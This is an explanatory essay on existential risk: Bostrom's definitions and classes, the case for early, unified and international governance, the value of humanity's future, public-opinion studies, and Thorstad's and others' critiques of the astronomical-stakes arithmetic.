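# Why Existential Risks Call for Early, Unified and International Governance

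## What is an existential risk, and how does it differ from other disasters?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An existential catastrophe is the event itself. Researchers study hazards such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence, and ask how likely each one is and what governments could do about it. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the term its present meaning and argued that these risks have features that make the ordinary ways of managing danger ineffective. His argument points towards an unusual kind of governance that would act before any harm occurs, cover the different hazards together and bind many states at once.

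Stories about the end of the world are very old, but human extinction is a recent idea in science. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, give several reasons for the delay. Most scientists denied that any species could die out until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to extinct animals, mammoths and mastodons. Many also thought of humans as separate from nature until Darwin, and religious accounts of the last days left little room for other accounts of how humanity might end. Until the second half of the twentieth century, the only thing scientists agreed could kill everybody was the slow running-down of the universe.

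Organised research on existential risk is only about two decades old, and Beard and Torres divide it into three waves. The first grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The second drew on an ethics centred on the long-term future, and the third came from contact with fields such as disaster studies and environmental science. The waves differ partly in how they define existential risk. Bostrom's definition is the usual starting point, and it reflects some of the first wave's assumptions.

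### Scope, severity and permanence

Bostrom reached his definition by sorting risks into a grid by scope and severity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, and severity (which he called intensity in 2002) is how badly each member would fare. The grid leaves out a third dimension, probability. The 2002 version had six cells, with three levels of scope (personal, local and global) and two of severity (endurable and terminal). Victims of an endurable harm can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal harm kills them, or cripples them so badly that they can never live the sort of life they hoped for. Existential risks were those that were both global and terminal.

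In 2013 Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, enlarged the grid. He renamed the terminal column "crushing", added a column for imperceptible harms such as the loss of one hair, and added two levels of scope that extend through time. A trans-generational harm affects humanity for numerous generations, and a pan-generational one affects all or almost all the generations to come. His examples for the two main columns are these:

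| Scope | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational | A dark age | Ageing |
| Pan-generational | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential catastrophe |

Ageing helps to explain the extra rows. It kills everyone, so it looks both global and terminal on the 2002 grid, but it does not end the human line. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, suspects that this case prompted the change, which first appeared in a 2008 version by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Torres objects that the new rows mix two measures. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how far a harm reaches in space, while the later additions describe its reach in time as well, so a single axis has no place for a survivable mutation that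 one family passes down indefinitely. Torres would give space and time an axis each. This is a good objection to the diagram, but it does little to weaken the concept, because on either scheme an existential catastrophe affects all of humanity and nobody can later undo it.

The wording of the definition also changed. In 2002 it covered outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the 2013 definition, the extinction must be premature and the lost potential must be for desirable development. A civilisation that flourished until the universe ran out of usable energy would therefore not have suffered an existential catastrophe. The same is true of a civilisation whose members evolved, or altered themselves, until biologists no longer recognised them as *Homo sapiens*, because Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent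 life that originated on Earth.

Bostrom distinguishes four classes of existential risk, all defined in relation to technological maturity, a state in which humanity's productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and does not recover. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in an irreparably bad way that achieves only a small part of the possible value, as might happen if machines without consciousness replaced all conscious beings. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later destroys them permanently.

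Extinction is the least contentious of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. A society that lived contentedly for a million years but never approached the technological maximum would count as permanent stagnation, which readers who do not share Bostrom's view of what humanity is for may find hard to accept. Bostrom says that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. Under this broad definition, a stable and repressive world regime can itself be an existential catastrophe.

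A global catastrophic risk, by contrast, threatens very great harm worldwide, but humanity might recover from it. One common threshold is the death of 10% of the world's population. Bostrom's examples of global but endurable disasters include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, though he adds that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable. He also does not consider a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan an existential risk. An all-out war between the United States and Russia is harder to classify because nobody knows how severely it would affect the climate or whether civilisation would recover.

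Bostrom defines risk by the evidence people have at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still considers it an existential risk at the time because people could not yet rule it out. By the same reasoning, a large nuclear war can be a global catastrophic risk and, with some smaller probability, an existential one.

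### Why most of the risk seems to come from human activity

Natural risks come from sources such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, while anthropogenic risks come from human activity. Bostrom holds that anthropogenic risks make up the great bulk of existential risk in the foreseeable future, and his argument starts from humanity's record of survival. *Homo sapiens* has lived with natural hazards for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If those hazards had carried a constant 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been less than one in a trillion. At a constant 0.1% per century, it would have been about 5%. The natural risk of extinction per century is therefore probably very small.

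Bostrom acknowledges that only survivors can do this calculation, and they would find a record of survival however dangerous their planet had been, so independent evidence matters. According to figures Bostrom used in 2002, a body at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and a body would probably have to be 3 to 10 km across to cause human extinction.

No comparable record exists for human-made hazards. Nuclear weapons date only from 1945, and some of the technologies that worry Bostrom most do not yet exist in the form he fears. The lack of a record removes a source of reassurance, but it does not by itself show that the danger is high. Bostrom relies on particular scenarios to support that claim. As new technology gives people more power to change the world and their own biology, the consequences grow, intended or not. He names advanced biotechnology, molecular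 nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) and machine intelligence as the leading sources of concern. He concedes that many of the scenarios are speculative and that no rigorous statistical method can assign them precise probabilities.

One of his examples did happen, on a small scale. Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive virus to control mice modified the mousepox virus and accidentally produced a strain that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. The work soon appeared in the open scientific literature. The virus does not affect humans, so the case is evidence of how a dangerous organism might arise, but offers little evidence of how likely extinction is.

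The 2002 paper also ranks eleven kinds of sudden extinction roughly by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, nuclear war second, natural disease ninth, and an asteroid or comet impact tenth. Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion, and it is best read as his own judgement at the time.

Human choices also affect the risk from natural hazards. Bostrom notes that travel, the food trade and city life help new diseases spread, whatever their origin. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) go further and argue that the collapse of a complex system such as civilisation may owe more to its vulnerabilities and exposure than to the hazard that triggers it. If so, governments can reduce the danger even from hazards they cannot prevent, such as volcanic eruptions, by making fewer people dependent on a single harvest.

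### The features that defeat ordinary risk management

Road safety shows how societies usually deal with danger. After a crash, investigators find out why it happened, and legislators or engineers make changes, such as requiring seat belts or redesigning a junction. A crash may kill the people in it, but everyone else survives to apply the lesson, and crashes are frequent enough to show whether the change works. This is reactive, or ex post, governance, which means waiting for harm, limiting it, and then changing the rules to prevent a repeat. Ex ante governance means putting rules and other measures in place before any harm has occurred. Road safety includes some of this too, since regulators can require tests before a car goes on sale, but those tests are based on lessons from earlier crashes.

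Bostrom's *Existential Risks* lists four features that distinguish existential risks from other disasters. The first is that we cannot manage them by trial and error, because after an extinction nobody is left to learn. Torres observes that this also holds for existential catastrophes that people survive, because recovery from them is impossible by definition. The subjects of a permanent world tyranny might understand how their ancestors went wrong, but they could not use that knowledge to escape. Bostrom concludes that we need a proactive approach, with the foresight to anticipate new threats and a willingness to accept the moral and economic burdens of prevention. This is the main argument for early governance. However, the precautions must be good enough the first time, and Bostrom wrote in 2013 that few institutions can consistently meet that standard.

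Bostrom next points out that people developed their institutions, moral norms, social attitudes and security policies through long experience of other dangers, from wild animals and poisonous food to Chernobyl, the world wars, smallpox and AIDS. None of these dangers, however terrible, decided the fate of the species. An existential catastrophe has never happened, so people may find it hard to take the prospect as seriously as they should, and Bostrom thinks that collective fear is probably out of proportion to the threat. He suspects that fiction makes this worse. Films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly with no heroes to save it, so viewers may come to think such an ending less plausible than an invasion that the heroes defeat.

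This gives a further reason to act early, because habits formed by past disasters will not prompt anyone to prepare for a new kind. It supports unified governance, meaning one assessment or institution for several existential hazards, only indirectly. Existing arrangements may well be inadequate, but governments could reform each of them or set up a separate new regime for each hazard. The case for unity also requires that separate institutions would leave gaps. If institutions tend to form around disasters that have already happened, nobody may be responsible for hazards without a precedent, and a body that looks across the whole field has a better chance of noticing them. Bostrom's 2002 classification gives this some support, because each of its categories includes an entry for something unforeseen, and no specialist agency can take charge of a hazard that nobody has yet imagined.

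The case for international governance rests mostly on the third feature. Reducing existential risk is a global public good because nobody can be excluded from the benefit and one person's safety does not use up another's. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. Bostrom also argues that laws in most countries may achieve little if a few others go ahead with a dangerous technology. The number of states that must take part depends on the hazard. He wrote in 2013 that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for everyone, whereas giving up a dangerous line of research might require every state to join. In 2002 he wrote that respect for national sovereignty is no legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. The public-goods argument does not establish that claim. It gives states a reason to share the costs, but using force against a state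 that refuses needs a separate justification.

The last feature is harm to future generations. Counting their welfare multiplies the loss by a factor that depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits receive less weight than present ones. This does not directly imply that governance should be early, unified or international. It mainly affects how much prevention is worth paying for, and so how much weight the other three features deserve. But it also complicates the case for international action. Bostrom pointed out in 2013 that even a world state would capture only a small fraction of the benefits of existential safety, because most of them would go to people who do not yet exist and cannot pay for it. Even if all of today's governments agreed to share the costs fairly, they could still spend too little on prevention.

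## Why might the loss of humanity's future outweigh other losses?

How much prevention is worth paying for depends on what an existential catastrophe would destroy. Like other disasters, it could kill billions of people who are alive now. Unlike them, it would also take away everything humanity might have gone on to do. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave the best-known argument that the loss of the future is the larger of the two. He compared three outcomes:

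1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which step down is greater. The step from peace to the 99% war causes far more deaths. With today's population of about eight billion, that war would kill 7.92 billion people, and killing everyone else would add 80 million. Parfit expected most people to consider the first step greater. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was very much greater, because only that step ends human history. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the billion years were a day, 5,000 years of civilisation would take up less than half a second.

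The argument depends on the survivors of the 99% war being able to recover. If 80 million scattered people could never rebuild, that war would itself be an existential catastrophe, of the kind Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, and killing the survivors too would add much less to the loss.

Parfit thought that two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total sum of happiness, would point to the vast amount of happiness that extinction would prevent. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community. They would also judge extinction extremely bad, because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries.

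### How large the future could be

Bostrom quantified the utilitarian version of the argument in 2013. He assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. He then gave three estimates of how much life the future could hold.

| Estimate | Main assumptions |
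|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ human lives | The Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time |
| 10³⁴ years of biological human life | Humanity settles the reachable universe, where one star in 1,000 has a planet that supports a billion people for a billion years |
| 10⁵⁴ years of life as brain emulations (minds running on computers) | Each star powers 10⁴² computer operations per second for 5 billion years, and one mind needs 10¹⁷ per second |

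The Earth-bound figure assumes a population of a billion lasting a billion years, which makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom concedes that several values in the biological estimate are debatable, but says that changing them by a few orders of magnitude would still leave an astronomical total. On his figures for emulation, a single star could run 10²⁵ minds, which over 5 billion years would live through more years than all the biological humans in the 10³⁴-year estimate. The emulation estimate depends on a much larger assumption, that emulated minds would be conscious, and none of those years would count if they were not.

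Bostrom next calculated expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a measure cuts existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, and 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the measure is worth as much as saving 10⁸, or 100 million, people.

Bostrom's other example uses the emulation estimate of about 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives this figure only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then be worth 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom's text, however, gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰. The error understates his case, so his conclusion still stands. But if an error of a factor of ten billion makes no difference to the conclusion, then the conclusion depends almost entirely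 on the assumed size of the future.

Bostrom suggests one might argue from these figures that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than the certain saving of a billion lives. By the same reasoning, he writes that putting humanity on a good course matters much more than doing so quickly, and that even a delay of several million years would be brief on this scale. Both arguments assume that humanity, once past the danger, would have the future he describes. Critics dispute this assumption, the value he gives to possible people, his refusal to discount the future and his reliance on tiny probabilities.

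### Maxipok

Bostrom summarised his conclusion in a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok resembles the better-known maximin principle, which is to choose the action with the best worst case, but the two can lead to opposite choices.

Suppose a government can either spend heavily to cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, or leave the risk at 10% and spend the money on making its citizens more comfortable. Extinction is the worst case under either policy. Under maximin, the government should therefore choose comfort, since people would at least live better before extinction. Under maxipok, it should cut the risk. Bostrom points out that nobody can reduce existential risk to zero, so maximin would always require people to act as if extinction were coming.

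Maxipok makes no distinction among the outcomes it counts as OK, which would include a world war from which humanity recovered. Bostrom offers the rule only as an aid to setting priorities for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, and he accepts that there are other moral ends. The rule is therefore a weak basis for claiming that governments may do anything to reduce existential risk.

### Grounds that do not rest on counting future lives

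Some philosophers deny that the loss of future lives makes extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) attribute this view to Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, and dispute it in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. If Finneron-Burns and Frick are right, Bostrom's calculations have little bearing on how wrong it would be to cause extinction. There are several other reasons to prevent extinction, but not all of them support Parfit's ranking.

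A sudden extinction would kill everyone now alive, which is the plainest reason to prevent it. Bostrom adds that it would frustrate many strong preferences, and that most people would probably favour prevention after informed deliberation, even if nobody spoke for future generations. These are strong reasons to act, but if we counted only the interests of living people, a war that killed 99% of them would be almost as bad as extinction, and a catastrophe 300 years away would matter little.

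The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people need others to come after them in order to live well themselves. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In his view, many activities would then lose much of their point. Cancer research is an obvious case, since its benefits may take decades to arrive, but he thinks the same would be true of much else that people value.

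Knutzen (2023) observes in *Unfinished Business* that Scheffler's account is fundamentally conservative. People want the things they value to last, so a culture that continued forever without changing would satisfy them. If so, the account gives a reason to fear extinction but much less reason to fear permanent stagnation.

Robert Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a critical discussion of Parfit's book, proposes a basis that leaves more room for change. He regards the future of humanity as a vast shared project, or a network of overlapping ones, that includes the search for knowledge, the hope of a more just and peaceful society, particular cultural traditions, and people's interest in the lives of their children and grandchildren. He values the continuity of this project as well as how well people fare at each moment, and he thinks we owe the project some loyalty.

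Knutzen develops a similar idea from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if the human story stopped while long-term endeavours were unfinished. Knutzen's main example is science. He argues that justice cannot be the basic reason for humanity to continue, because the duty to create fair institutions applies only if people will live under them. Ending hunger may be more urgent than sending a probe into space, but it is not a reason to keep the human story going, whereas discovering whether intelligent life exists elsewhere could be. He therefore disagrees with Parfit's second group, who counted progress towards a just world among the things extinction would destroy.

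Unfinished projects may not give humanity a reason to continue indefinitely. Bostrom notes that James Lenman thinks it matters little when humanity ends, as long as it is not too soon.

Other arguments appeal to duty. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology had given people a new power to end or deform human life, and that ethics therefore needed a new command: to act only in ways compatible with the continuation of genuine human life. Jonas did not derive this duty from any rights of the unborn. He allowed individuals to gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of humanity. His rule prohibits such gambles outright rather than weighing them, so it is hard to apply when every available policy carries some risk.

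The living may also have duties to the dead. Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that causing extinction would be wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it, because earlier generations gave up lives and livelihoods for posterity and extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns (2021) replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that bringing people into existence benefits them. If that objection succeeds, the argument depends more on the dispute about possible people than it first appears to.

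Appeals to shared projects and duties can explain why killing all of humanity would be so much worse than killing 99%, since a society that recovered could resume the old projects. But none of them implies that cutting existential risk by one part in a hundred million is worth more than saving millions of people today. A government that accepted these appeals would have good reason to spend on prevention, but would still have to weigh that spending against other needs.

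Bostrom's remaining argument starts from moral uncertainty. People may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, and they may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. Preserving humanity's ability to find out and change course therefore has option value, which is the value of keeping choices open. Later generations can correct a mistake about values only if humanity survives. The argument also requires those generations to have better judgement than ours and the freedom to use it. Bostrom accounts for this by asking for greater knowledge and coordination as well as survival, and for values that do not become corrupted. A permanent tyranny would destroy much of the option value even though humanity would survive.

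### How people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction about public opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They began by asking 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. On a seven-point scale of how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent extinction, these participants averaged 6.0.

In the main experiment, 1,251 British participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely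 bad".

A control group read only the outcomes. To weaken the focus on human suffering, Schubert and colleagues had one group read about zebras and another about people who became sterile instead of dying. They reminded a further group to consider the long-term consequences. In a utopian version, humanity went on, after recovering if necessary, to a very long future without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. They gave only the control and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

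The percentages below are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among participants who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
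| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about how most people compare the losses. The change from 99% to 80% makes the result more striking, because the step to extinction then adds a fifth of the world's population to the deaths instead of a hundredth, and most participants still judged it the smaller step. Only a minority shared Parfit's own view, but a short reminder about the future roughly doubled that share, and a description of a wonderful future raised it to a majority. In the British, American and student samples, all differences from the control group were statistically significant except that for sterility among the Americans. Among people committed to reducing existential risk, large majorities found extinction uniquely bad in both versions, with no significant difference between the two.

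Many people therefore seem to accept that extinction would be uniquely bad if the future were very long and very good, but they may doubt that it will be. The 183 Americans in the first study expected a future only about as good as the present, and those who expected a better one tended to think extinction worse. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert (2019) concludes that lay views on the question may be relatively unstable.

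The design drops everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order, and the share dropped differed between versions. Among the Oxford students, it was 34% in the control group and 15% in the utopian group, so the remaining participants were no longer strictly comparable. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the effect of the utopian version is large and appears in all three samples drawn from outside the existential-risk community.

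More recent surveys measured how much priority people think extinction should have, rather than repeating Parfit's comparison. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two-thirds of American participants and 70% of Chinese participants thought extinction within the next century would be bad. The reasons the Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, which are closer to the arguments of Adams and Jonas than to a sum of happiness. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

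Coleman and colleagues also gave some participants a 10–15 minute lesson in expected value, the method behind Bostrom's argument. The lesson did not raise the priority they gave to preventing extinction, and their median estimate of the likelihood of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group. The participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, or their priorities may be too settled for a short lesson to change.

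## Do the objections to the argument from astronomical stakes succeed?

If Bostrom's figures are right, almost any reduction in existential risk outweighs everything else a government could do. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a more general view, strong longtermism. On this view, in today's most important decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Critics dispute the arithmetic behind such claims, the ethics, and the use of expected value.

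### Why greater danger may not make prevention more valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that more happy lives are better and that people should maximise expected value. He objects that estimates of the stakes are still far too high. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) begins with a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord. In this model, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction.

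The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Multiplying each chance by v and adding the results gives the expected value of the future:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth 4v. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999v.

Suppose a policy cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for later centuries, or v/r in total. The policy therefore adds fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on the level of risk.

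Halving a risk of 20%, for example, raises the chance of surviving the century from 80% to 90%. Survival is worth 5v, so the value of the future rises from 4v to 4.5v, a gain of 0.5v. Halving a risk of 2% raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point, but survival is then worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.5v. When the risk is higher, halving it reduces the danger this century by more, but the people saved are also more likely to perish in a later century.

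With Bostrom's population of a billion, v is a billion lives. At 20% risk, his cut of one millionth of a percentage point would then save about 50 expected lives, rather than the 100 million he calculated.

Thorstad then makes the model more generous. If each century's value grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the first, halving this century's risk adds 2.5v when the risk is 20% and 250v when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the number, the gains are 22.5v and about 250,000v. Halving the risk in every century, with no growth in value, adds only 5v at 20% risk. In all these cases, high estimates of risk keep the gain modest, although people often cite them as the reason to prioritize prevention.

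Prevention is still important under this model. Halving the risk of extinction would add half of v, which is worth as much as fifty years of life for the whole human population, so a government that could do this would have an excellent reason to. But the model casts doubt on the claim about minuscule reductions. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its level would add a trillionth of v, which with eight billion people is less than one year of one person's life.

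### Is humanity in a time of perils?

The calculation changes if the danger is temporary. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the coming centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. A future at the lower risk is worth 9,999v. Halving this century's risk still raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, but humanity can expect a far longer future if it survives, so the gain is about 1,000v.

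If the perilous period lasts N centuries, the gain is fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S, where S is the value of a future at the lower risk. The first term never exceeds v. The second shrinks quickly as N grows, because humanity must survive the other N − 1 perilous centuries to reach safety. The table applies the formula to a policy that halves this century's risk from 20% to 10%.

| Later risk per century | 1 perilous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
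|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10v | 8.1v | 4.4v | 1.8v | 0.6v | 0.5v |
| 0.1% | 100v | 80v | 41v | 14v | 1.9v | 0.5v |
| 0.01% | 1,000v | 800v | 410v | 135v | 15v | 0.5v |

Very large gains therefore require the dangerous period to be short and the period after it to be almost completely safe. Thorstad doubts both conditions will hold. People who think the risk is high usually attribute it to powerful new technology, which will probably become even more powerful, so they need a reason to expect safety to catch up.

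The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to manage its powers, and Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce risk so much. He calculates that if a country with 5% of the world's people joined a united humanity, the population it acted for would grow only twentyfold. But this calculation omits that a united world could also stop a reckless minority from endangering everyone, a benefit that does not depend on how many people each government represents.

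The argument from space settlement is weaker. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. Settlements within a few light-months of Earth would offer little protection against a determined human enemy or a hostile artificial intelligence. Settlements around distant stars might protect against these threats, but they are probably many centuries off.

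Thorstad takes an economic argument that Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2020 more seriously. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. If they allocate resources optimally, risk can rise before falling towards zero. Thorstad objects that danger comes from consumption in Aschenbrenner's model, while most of the feared risks come from technology. Safety research can also create danger, since a system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. And real societies do not allocate resources optimally.

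A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), addresses some of these doubts. It allows technological development itself to create risk, and finds that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive, because development can bring protective technology sooner and make a planner willing to spend more on safety. But no planner chooses for the whole world, so whether growing wealth brings the time of perils to an end depends partly on governance, and in particular on whether states can cooperate.

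Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that the hypothesis does not need to be probable, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. In the example above, a 1% credence in the 1,000v case adds 10v, twenty times the gain in the simple model. A credence of one in 2,000 would add as much as the simple model does.

Thorstad (2025), in *The nontrivial probability gambit*, answers that people cannot simply assume a probability of 1%. The version that yields the largest values combines several claims: risk is 10–20% this century, it will fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and it will then stay low for a million or a billion years. Countless other stories about the future are equally specific, and most must have tiny probabilities because they cannot all be true. Chappell replies in a comment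 that people can reasonably differ about what is implausible before anyone has argued for it, and that Thorstad's scepticism needs a defence too.

Chappell's position is more convincing for moderate versions of the hypothesis. Economic incentives and better institutions can make humanity safer, and it seems overconfident to put the chance that they will make it much safer below one in 2,000. This does not support Bostrom's highest figures, which require the risk to fall far below 0.01% a century.

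The risk could also fall gradually, from 20% in the first century to 10% in the second, and in general to 20% divided by the century's number. Over a billion years the future would then be worth about 430,000v, and halving the first century's risk would add more than 50,000v. One commenter on Chappell's essay defends a decline roughly like this, noting that survival through many centuries is evidence of low risk. However, such evidence changes only people's estimate of the risk. If the risk is constant but unknown, halving it in the first century adds 0.5v at any level of risk, so the expected gain is also 0.5v. The larger gain requires the risk itself to fall, which again depends on what people do.

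### How long the future will be and how many people it will hold

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ cut in existential risk looks small only because it applies to the total risk over a billion years. If the risk were constant, it would have to be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists' estimates for this century. People today also have little control over risks in the distant future.

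This point, too, is weaker if the risk is not constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would seem overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years. If humanity had a 10% chance of lasting that long after surviving this century, the cut in this century's risk that Bostrom considers would still be worth ten million lives.

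Removing one danger is also worth less when others remain. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of a $250 billion programme that cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. On the highest of their three estimates of that risk, the programme would cost between 13 cents and $5 for each year of life it would save. Thorstad includes a total existential risk of 20% a century in the calculation, which raises the cost to $50–200. If the programme reduces only this century's risk, the cost is $250–1,000.

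Thorstad compares these figures with about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities, so a donor might prefer the charities. But many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, and by that standard the programme would still be a bargain. It would not be a bargain on the lowest of the three risk estimates, where his corrections raise the cost to between $60,000 and $3.1 million per year of life.

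The future may also hold fewer people than Bostrom supposes. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, compared with more than five in 1965, and many countries are well below the two or so needed to keep a population stable. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever live, even without a catastrophe. A 10⁻⁸ chance of saving that future would be worth at most 300 lives.

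Critics of such projections expect groups with large families to become a bigger share of the population, or technology to make raising children easier. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups too, that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size, and that washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the decline. These are good reasons to expect a smaller population over the next century or two. They are much weaker evidence about the next million years, since a return to two children per woman at any point before the population became too small would still make a very long future possible.

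The problem remains even if humanity settles space rapidly. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on long-term survival with spending it on health care now, assuming that humanity will later spread through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light. He found that spending on survival does more good if extinction risk is below about 1.3% a century. If settlers spend a thousand years developing each new system before moving on, as Thorstad assumes, the threshold falls to about 0.15%.

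### Do possible people count?

Bostrom's sums rest on the total view, on which adding a happy life makes the world better. Person-affecting views deny this, because they hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist cannot lose anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. If he was right, the size of the future hardly matters, because adding even 10⁵² happy lives would not make the world better. Thorstad agrees that this kind of neutrality could defeat the argument even when the numbers are astronomical.

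Neutrality has awkward consequences. Parfit imagined a policy that raises living standards now but causes a disaster centuries later. The policy also changes which couples meet and when they conceive, so the disaster's victims would not have existed under a safer policy. If their lives are still worth living, the policy is worse for none of them, yet it seems plainly wrong. The philosopher John Broome pointed out that if having a fairly happy child and having a very happy child are each exactly as good as having no child, the two children's lives must be equally good, which is false. Defenders of neutrality can answer that the options are incomparable rather than equal, but they then give up a simple ranking of outcomes.

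Most people also accept an exception, which philosophers call the asymmetry. Creating a child who will certainly live in agony is wrong, even though nobody has a duty to create a happy one. But any long future will include some terrible lives. If the happy ones cannot compensate for them, even a wonderful future is bad on balance, and extinction through painless, universal sterility might be an improvement.

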